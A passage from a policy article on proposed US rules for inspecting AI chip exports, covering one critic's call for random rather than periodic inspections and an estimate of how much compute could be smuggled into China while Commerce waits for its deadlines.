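Rehman makes the opposite complaint. The March text she examined allows "periodic" inspections, as does the June text. If a company knows when inspectors are coming, it can move incriminating equipment out, or bring replicas in, as prosecutors say the defendants did in the Super Micro case. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, wants random or very short-notice visits like those used in nuclear inspections.

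Her objection to the word is sound, but Commerce could fix the problem without changing the bill. An inspector who visits four times a year on unpredictable dates is still inspecting periodically. However, companies might lobby for fixed dates, and Commerce might agree.

Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, but she points out that they are maximums. Commerce could act sooner, and she wants people to press it to do so. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 480,000 H100e into China in 2025. At that rate, the roughly six extra months between the May 2025 deadline and the June 2026 one would be enough to smuggle:

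480,000 × 185 ÷ 365 ≈ 240,000 H100e

The checks would not have stopped all of that, and a rushed system might have stopped very little. But even a partial system could keep a lot of compute from being diverted if Commerce introduced it a few months early, starting with the buyers and routes it already suspects.
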